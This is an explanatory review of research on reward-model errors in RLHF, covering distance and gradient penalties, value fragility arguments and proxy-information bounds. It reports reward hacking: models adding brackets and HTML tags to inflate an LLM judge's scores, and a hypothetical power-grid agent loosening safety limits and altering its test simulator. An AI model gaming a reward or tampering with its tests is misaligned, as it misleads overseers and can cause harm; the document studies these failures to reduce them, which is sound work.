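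Their tests suggest that real reward models fall into the safe case. They used the Starling 7B reward model to score 16,000 responses from a Llama model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for unusual text with very high scores. If a model gave the best text they found as 1% of its responses, the KL divergence would be 13.35 and the average score would rise by less than 0.03.

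Future reward models could have heavier tails, but developers can prevent this by capping the score. A cap does not make errors independent of true utility, though, and Kwa and colleagues think the two are not independent in practice. If responses with large errors also tend to be worse, training can reduce quality even when the tails are light.

### The chi-squared penalty

The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of π(y)/π₀(y), so it still permits responses that the baseline almost never gives. The chi-squared divergence averages (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over responses drawn from the baseline, so it penalizes these rare responses more heavily.

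The χ² divergence of the new policy from the baseline also limits how much a reward model's accuracy can decline. Developers usually train the reward model on the baseline's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error on the baseline's. If the divergence is 8, the average error is at most three times that root-mean-square error.

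*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares how much more likely a response can become under a KL penalty with and without an added chi-squared term. If rewards range from 0 to R, the response's probability can grow by a factor of up to about exp(R/β) with KL alone and about 1 + R/β with the added term. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

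In their example, the baseline gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It very rarely gives an excellent response, worth 1, or a bad one, worth 0. The remaining responses are also worth 0. If each rare response has a probability of 1 in 2,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither appears in 1,000 comparisons. The reward model may then confuse the two. With β = 0.05, the KL-regularized model gives the bad response 96% of the time, while the model with both penalties gives it about 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the decent one.

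Huang and colleagues added the chi-squared term to DPO and tested it on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary to a baseline summary.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | With the chi-squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
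| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The difference is not significant at the standard setting (first row). The chi-squared term mainly protects developers who train for too long or choose too weak a penalty. Part of this protection comes from the penalty being stronger at the same β.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtain a guarantee about true reward itself, without counting the penalty as a benefit. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the baseline policy, and measure improvements in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

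true improvement ≥ (1/c)·[proxy improvement − √((1 − c²)·χ²)]

True reward must rise by at least 0.19 if the correlation is 0.8, the chi-squared divergence is 0.25 and the proxy improvement is 0.45. If the proxy improvement were below 0.3, the formula would not guarantee any increase in true reward.

In the language-model test, a larger reward model was used as the true reward. The median true reward was 16.37 for the baseline, 9.16 after training without a regularizer, 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the test mainly shows that training with a penalty gives a higher true reward than training without one.

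In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the choice of what to penalize mattered more than the choice of formula. The proxy put too much weight on the price of insulin. A controller that gave slightly less at each step stayed close to the baseline in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose eventually moved far outside the healthy range. The true rewards, in thousands, were:

| Training | KL | Chi-squared |
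|---|---|---|
| Penalty on changes in individual actions | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on changes in the states reached and actions taken | −48.9 | −47.6 |

The baseline scored −72.6, and training without a penalty produced a score of −599. The two ways of measuring change are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but not for an AI agent whose small actions accumulate.

### Reward models that are too flat to learn from

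The formula for the loss assumes that training reaches the best policy for the reward model. Reaching it can take a long time if the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the language model is likely to produce. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −⅓. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

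A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still have the problem. Razin and colleagues took a large reward model as the ground truth and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. A language model with 2.8 billion parameters improved much more slowly with the squeezed version than with less accurate reward models that scored its responses further apart. In the first couple of rounds of training, one of those less accurate models worked better than the ground truth itself.

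Across the few reward models in this experiment, score variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one round. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the group included the squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. In longer runs, the less accurate models stopped improving true reward sooner, and some began to reduce it.

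Squeezing the scores would do harm even if training were instantaneous. Dividing every score by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten, so the model would stay too close to the baseline. A developer could correct a uniform squeeze by reducing β, but a reward model can also give nearly equal scores to only the responses that one language model produces. This is why Razin and colleagues found that different reward models worked best for different language models.

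### The case for flat maxima

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that training should prefer flat maxima of the proxy, because reward hacking often happens at sharp ones. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the proxy. Their advice contrasts with the cases earlier in this report, where a flat proxy was a source of trouble.

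Suppose two responses mean nearly the same thing, but the reward model scores one much higher because of its odd formatting. If true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, at least one score must be wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the more often a policy produces such pairs, and the bigger the gap in scores, the larger the reward model's prediction error must be. They also prove, in a simplified setting with continuous actions and a smooth reward model, that such pairs are less likely when the average score stays high after small changes to the policy's parameters.

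To find flat maxima, a regularizer can penalize the squared length of the gradient of the average score with respect to the language model's parameters. The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak but large on the sides of a sharp one, so the penalty steers training towards broader peaks. A program estimates the penalty's effect by calculating the gradient at two nearby settings of the parameters. On one maths task, this increased the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

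Their first experiments used an indirect method. They kept a KL penalty but regularly replaced its baseline with the current model, then trained long enough after each replacement for the gradient to shrink. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the current responses. On Reddit summaries, this raised the success rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 62% to 78%. Replacing the baseline also weakens the penalty, but choosing a smaller β instead did not work as well.

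The table shows the results of penalizing the gradient directly. For general instructions, the score is the percentage of responses that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer. For school maths, it is the percentage of correct answers.

| Task and source of reward | Parameters | No regularizer | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
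| General instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| General instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| School maths, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| School maths, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| School maths, language model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| School maths, language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

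The gradient penalty did best in every comparison. It helped most when the reward came from a language model judging maths answers, which is easy to exploit. Without a regularizer, the smaller model learned to add brackets and HTML tags that raised the judge's scores, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient grew as the exploitation began. All these models are far smaller than current commercial ones, so it is uncertain whether the penalty's advantage would persist at full scale.

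Image generators provide similar evidence. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) measured sharpness, or how much small changes to an image could raise its score, while Stable Diffusion was training. Sharpness had correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 with two measures of human preference. Sharpness and preference both change during training, so the correlations do not prove that sharpness causes the decline in preference.

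Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show whether their method avoids regions where the proxy is flat but wrong. They write that if a proxy has such regions, a small gradient would be misleading and the gradient penalty could even cause reward hacking, though they did not see this in their experiments.

### What is flat, and which errors does each penalty catch?

The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern flatness in different spaces.

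| What is flat | As a function of | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | The probabilities of responses | A small error in the reward can move the policy a long way |
| Average score, early in training | The language model's parameters | Learning is slow |
| Average score, near the final policy | The language model's parameters | The policy is less likely to depend on a narrow error |

A gradient penalty cannot replace a distance penalty, because it does not reduce the shift caused by a slope error. If a proxy has curvature k, a slope error of g moves its maximum by g/k. The proxy's gradient is zero at the new maximum, so subtracting a multiple of the squared gradient leaves that maximum where it is, however flat the proxy is. A distance penalty adds curvature, which reduces the movement. If k is zero, the gradient is the same everywhere, so a gradient penalty does nothing to stop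 the outcome from drifting without limit.

If a reward model slightly overrates every additional sentence, two responses of similar length get similar scores, so the error doesn't show up as a sharp difference between them. Training can still make responses far too long. A penalty on distance from the baseline limits this drift.

A distance penalty does little to prevent exploits that the baseline already uses occasionally. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that the reward model overrates by 0.4 points, and all responses are otherwise equal. With β = 0.05, the best policy under the KL penalty uses the trick 75% of the time. Wahi similarly argues that distance from the baseline cannot rank methods by their vulnerability, because a small change may concentrate on a nearby error in the proxy, while a large one may lead to responses that the proxy scores accurately. In one of Wahi's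 examples, a prompt edit raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system did not become more precise at identifying defects.

A gradient penalty may catch such a trick if removing the trick barely changes the meaning of a response but sharply lowers its score. In the tests on general instructions, the gradient penalty replaced the KL penalty, so the results do not show whether using both would work better. The local analysis gives a reason to try both, since each penalty addresses an error the other can miss.

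Two other methods use more specific information about the likely errors. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that smoothness does not keep training on the directions that matter for the task, so it restricts updates to a small set of directions taken from a trusted course of training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reweights each response by how robust the sign of its advantage is, meaning whether the response would still count as better or worse than average if the reward model were slightly different.

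Developers can look for narrow errors by rewriting high-scoring responses without changing their meaning and scoring them again. A large drop suggests that the original score depended on something superficial. If the score stays high, the reward model may still have a broad error, such as a preference for length, and finding it requires a judgement from outside the reward model.

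## Where does the local picture break down, and is human value steep in many directions?

The formula ½ δᵀHδ is reliable only for small misses. For larger ones, true utility may fall much faster or much more slowly than the formula predicts. This error matters most in flat directions, where an optimizer can move far.

### A flat direction that gets steeper

Suppose true utility depends on one choice, x:

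U(x) = −0.005x² − x⁴

The best outcome is x = 0. The curvature there is 0.01, so this direction looks very flat.

| Miss | Quadratic estimate of the loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 81.045 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10,000.5 |

In the flat direction, most of the loss beyond a miss of about 0.07 comes from the fourth-power term, which H leaves out. A miss of 1 in a stiff direction with a constant curvature of 100 produces a loss of 50, roughly 50 times the loss from the same miss in the flat direction. But beyond a miss of about 7, the loss is larger in the flat direction.

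Armstrong's two-sided bound still holds, but its upper limit depends on the highest curvature between the best outcome and the chosen one. For a miss of 1, that curvature is 12.01 and the limit is about 6. A designer who measures curvature only at the best outcome cannot calculate this limit.

The extra steepness can also protect people. If the proxy includes the fourth-power term, a slope error of 1 moves the outcome by 0.63 and causes a loss of 0.16, while the local formula predicts a move of 100 and a loss of 50. If the designer builds the proxy from H alone, the optimizer moves the outcome by 100, and the true loss is about 100 million.

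If the best outcome lies on a constraint boundary, even a tiny miss can cause a first-order loss.

### Thresholds and goods that multiply

Some losses barely affect the curvature at x*. When a house is at 21 °C, a one-degree change slightly affects comfort but doesn't affect the water pipes. Below freezing, the pipes burst. Someone who answers questions about 20 °C and 22 °C has no reason to mention pipes. Even a smooth threshold can be practically undetectable from the curvature at the optimum. The loss 100/(1 + e^(−10(x − 5))) has a curvature of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ at x = 0, but the loss itself reaches 99.995 at x = 6.

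Goods can also multiply instead of adding up. Suppose utility is the product of five goods, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If all five are at 0.99, utility is 0.95. If four are at 1 and the fifth is at 0, utility is 0, even though the goods average 0.8. A large loss in one good can therefore destroy nearly all the value, even when small errors in that good barely matter. For example, if one of the five is e^(−0.005x²), its curvature at the optimum is only 0.01, but missing the optimum by 30 destroys 99% of the value.

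Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how good the long-term future could be, offers a toy model in which the future's value is the product of several factors. With five factors drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average value is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures fall below 0.034, and one in a thousand reaches 0.48. These figures depend heavily on how low each factor can go. If the factors ranged from 0.5 to 1, the average would be 0.24.

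### A bound that doesn't depend on curvature

True utility can also have several peaks. Suppose two distant peaks have heights of 1 and 0.99, and the proxy overrates the lower one by 0.02. The optimizer then moves to the lower peak. The quadratic formula could predict an enormous loss from such a large move, but the actual loss is 0.01.

A simple argument covers this case and many others. If the proxy V is within ε of true utility U at every outcome, then

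U(x̂) ≥ V(x̂) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because x̂ maximizes V. The welfare loss is therefore at most 2ε, regardless of the optimizer's power or the shape of U. A disaster requires a large error somewhere. For a loss of 1, the proxy must overrate x̂ or underrate x* by at least 0.5.

The bound concerns errors in utility, which can be large even when the error in the specification looks small. If a slope is wrong by 1, utility at a distance of 100 is wrong by 100. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research proposal, gives an extreme example. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of our values changes roughly one bit, and optimizing the result leads to the worst possible outcome. According to the proposal, small changes still have small effects when the loss function is smooth and bowl-shaped.

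### Can the loss of one value ruin the future?

These distinctions help with a long argument about human values. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, claims that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have almost all human values but lack one:

- A mind that never gets bored might replay a single perfect experience until the end of time.
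- A mind that wants the feeling of discovery or friendship, but does not care whether it is real, might live in a permanent illusion.
- A mind that does not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky does not expect a powerful AI system to notice such an omission and correct it. He argues that most possible optimizers would explore only as much as exploring helped them achieve their goals, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we evolved, so other minds need not share that desire.

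Yudkowsky in effect treats value as something like a product of factors, and each example sets one factor to zero. The conclusion follows if the factors do multiply and the optimizer has a reason to sacrifice the missing one. But the examples don't show what happens when an error is small. A mind with 90% of the human taste for novelty might build a future nearly as good as the best one. Yudkowsky also writes that "not every single blow will shatter all value". He claims only that more than one could, and he doesn't estimate how many.

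People also disagree about which factors belong in the product. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *An even deeper atheism* that several of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a blissful life in an illusion. Their true utility is flat in directions where Yudkowsky's falls to zero.

*No Easy Eutopia* lists many more ways in which a rich and peaceful future might go wrong, such as mistreating digital minds, adopting the wrong theory of wellbeing or choosing the wrong population size. It calls a moral view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. A view is very fussy if it holds that value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on such a view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the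 possible value.

Views that cap value can also be fussy. If good and bad things have separate caps, then on one natural model, using even one part in 10²² of all resources for bad ends prevents a future from reaching half the possible value. Forethought finds only a small class of views that are not fussy, and considers them implausible.

This is evidence that value falls steeply in many directions, but only relative to a very high peak. The essay accepts that a future with less than half the possible value could still be wonderful, whereas Yudkowsky predicts one that is nearly worthless. A narrow target also doesn't mean that people will miss it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce one.

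### Are learned values like learned faces?

Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that Yudkowsky's examples concern the wrong kind of error. Someone who writes down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. A system that learns from many examples makes different mistakes. Image generators trained on photographs almost never produce a face without a nose, and most of their faces look normal. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, Grace suggests, they might carry out a person's values better than that person does.

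Grace also doubts that human values are a single point. People differ from one another, and one person might reach different conclusions after reflecting in different circumstances. An AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than a future run by other people. The outcome depends on how far the learned values are from human ones and how much distance is tolerable, and Grace thinks nobody knows the latter. The distance could grow if the system has too few training examples or hides different goals until it is free to act on them.

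The 2ε bound supports Grace if the learned values are nearly right at every outcome the optimizer can reach. The face generators do not show that this condition would hold. A generator produces faces similar to those in its training data, whereas an optimizer looks for the outcome with the highest score, which may be unlike anything in the data. An optimizer is more like a search for the image that maximizes a face detector's score, and that image need not look like a face. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, language models exploited errors of this kind when they learned to get high scores from an automated maths judge by using brackets and HTML tags.

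The analogy to face generators works better for systems that imitate. Such a system produces typical good decisions, as a generator produces typical faces, and never searches for the cases where its model of human values is most wrong.

### How hard does the optimizer search?

Turner holds that whether value is fragile depends on how the optimizer acts. The same flawed description of human values could be disastrous in a system that maximizes it and mostly harmless in one that settles for a fairly good result.

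A quantilizer, one of the milder designs, ranks a trusted range of actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction, such as the top 1%. At 1%, no action is more than 100 times as likely as it would be if the system picked at random from the whole range. If one action in 100,000 is a disaster that the proxy overrates, a quantilizer picks a disaster at most once in 1,000 times. A maximizer picks a disaster every time if one has the highest score. The drawback is that a quantilizer seldom picks the best action.

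Grace expects many useful systems to fall well short of maximizing anything. A household robot could tidy the house reliably by following a huge number of fixed rules about what to do in each situation, without looking for strange new ways to make it tidier. Users suffer from some of the side effects of extreme optimization, so companies have a reason to prefer systems that optimize less. They have less reason to prevent side effects that harm other people.

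Turner's point is mathematically correct. The welfare loss depends on x̂, which depends on how thoroughly the optimizer searches and which states it can reach. Wentworth's toy model supports part of this point, since limits on the reachable states can leave only flat directions.

### Is there a general argument for fragility?

Carlsmith asks whether any formal argument shows that extreme optimization of slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. The closest he has found is extremal Goodhart, a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. True utility and the proxy are correlated among familiar outcomes, but a powerful optimizer searches a much larger space, where the correlation may disappear. If it does, we can't infer anything about true utility from a very high proxy score, so we should expect the average value of a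 random outcome, which is probably close to zero.

For example, suppose a proxy is exactly right about familiar outcomes, the best of which is worth 1. Unfamiliar outcomes are worth 0 on average, and the proxy's scores for them are unrelated to their true value. The proxy scores one in 1,000 of them above 1.

| Unfamiliar outcomes searched | Chance of choosing the best familiar outcome | Expected true utility |
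|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |

The result depends entirely on assuming that the proxy is useless outside familiar territory. If the proxy stays correlated with value there, searching harder can keep improving the outcome. In the earlier example with two independent, normally distributed goods, an optimizer with swapped weights achieved 80% of the possible improvement however long it searched. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive either, and wants an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down.

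Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. If any small difference in values is ruinous under extreme optimization, then almost every person's ideal future would be worthless to almost everyone else. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each see the other's ideal universe as a waste. Carlsmith doubts this, and thinks many people would create a future far better than a worthless one. He doesn't prove it, but his view challenges anyone who thinks fragility makes all imperfect AI values ruinous but not human ones.

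In a stronger claim, quoted by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky considers an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness and writes that the value created "falls off rapidly" if someone begins to mutate it. But the number of altered bytes is a poor measure of distance here. Changing a sign or the last decimal place of a weight can each alter a single byte, but only the change of sign is likely to matter.

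### Low average error is not enough

Developers cannot check a proxy at every outcome, so they measure its average error on a sample. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough average error ensures a low welfare loss. But for any fixed average error, some realistic ways of collecting the data still allow a large loss. The paper shows that similar problems persist when training penalizes departures from a baseline policy.

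Combining averages with the 2ε argument shows why. If an outcome is sampled with probability p, an average error of ε allows an error of up to ε/p at that outcome. If every outcome has a probability of at least p, the loss is at most ε/p. With a million possible outcomes, at least one has a probability of a millionth or less, however the developer samples them. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 by this argument therefore requires an average error below one ten-millionth.

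Cross and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where the proxy may be wrong about a limited fraction of outcomes. An AI system controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. If the proxy has the correct values for the first three settings but a value of 1 for the crash, it is wrong about only a quarter of the settings, yet the optimizer chooses the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and an error about one of them could be enough to make the optimizer choose a crash.

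In Cross and colleagues' model, values run from 0 to 1, so the result changes if people consider some outcomes perfect. A proxy can't score any outcome above 1, the value of a perfect outcome, so it guarantees the worst result only if it also underrates every perfect outcome. If 100 of 1,000 outcomes are perfect, the proxy has to be wrong about at least 101 of them all. In a continuous version of the model, they find that catastrophic proxies exist however strict the limit on disagreement is.

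Both papers study the worst proxy that passes a test, and neither estimates how often training would produce it. They still weaken the case for specifying only a few stiff directions when a designer measures those directions in one region and the optimizer can leave it. A proxy could have the right curvature in every stiff direction near x* and still assign too high a value to a disastrous outcome far away. Requiring smoothness would rule out some of these proxies, because an error at one outcome would then also appear at nearby outcomes. Neither Fluri and colleagues' general result nor the railway example relies on smoothness.

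### How much does a capable agent need to know?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about true utility a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. In their example, an untrained humanoid robot that knows nothing about the world or people's wishes just falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it. They call a result catastrophic if its utility falls below a threshold set between those two outcomes, so the danger comes from the agent's competence.

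In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability s, independently of all the others, and the agent can reach any given outcome with probability a. For the agent to end up with a safe outcome at least half the time, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [½ log₂(½/s) + ½ log₂(½/(1 − s))]

bits of information about true utility. The bracket measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome. The factor 1/a is there because the agent works down the proxy's ranking until it comes to an outcome it can reach. If it can reach only one in a billion, it passes about a billion entries on average, so the proxy has to rank a very large number of outcomes well.

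| Safe outcomes | Reachable outcomes | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 4 billion bits |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 9 billion bits |

A yes-or-no comparison provides at most one bit, so getting 4 billion bits from comparisons alone would take at least 4 billion of them. But human writing also provides information, and 4 billion bits is only half a gigabyte.

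Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, which overstates what their theorem implies. They argue that for an agent that maintains software, one outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. It would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

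The independence assumption matters even more, because it means that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of similar ones. True utility then has no slopes or curvature, and no direction is stiff or flat. The theorem therefore cannot test whether specifying a few stiff directions is enough, since that would depend on the regularity this assumption rules out.

Marklund and colleagues recognize this limitation and prove a second theorem, in which outcomes form known groups. All outcomes in a group are equally good, but the groups are still independent. The factor 1/a then depends on how often the agent can reach the most accessible group. They argue that this factor could still be in the millions or billions, because similar outcomes should be about equally reachable. That seems implausible for broad groups. An agent that runs a power grid can almost never bring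 about one exact record of future events, but it can usually bring about some record in which the lights stay on. If it can reach one such group half the time, the minimum in the first row of the table falls to about 8 bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a simple specification, though it doesn't show that 8 bits would be enough.

The power-grid example from Marklund and colleagues is more troubling for a designer than their theorem, because it involves a threshold. The agent's proxy counts outages and checks whether the software passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The proxy improves steadily while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but Marklund and colleagues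 argue that nobody could list all such tricks in advance.

They also prove that limiting the agent can make even a poor proxy useful. Suppose a designer can communicate only a small, fixed amount of information, and a KL penalty keeps the agent close to the best policies available without any information. If those policies are not always equally good, there is a proxy and a penalty strength for which the agent does better on average than any of them. The theorem does not establish how large the improvement is or how to find the right strength.

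Marklund and colleagues' results on information all concern an objective that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. An agent that can keep asking questions has an easier task, because people need to judge only the outcomes it is considering, including ones nobody had thought of at the start. The researchers consider this a promising way to reduce the risk without giving up capability, but they leave open under what conditions it would prevent a catastrophe.
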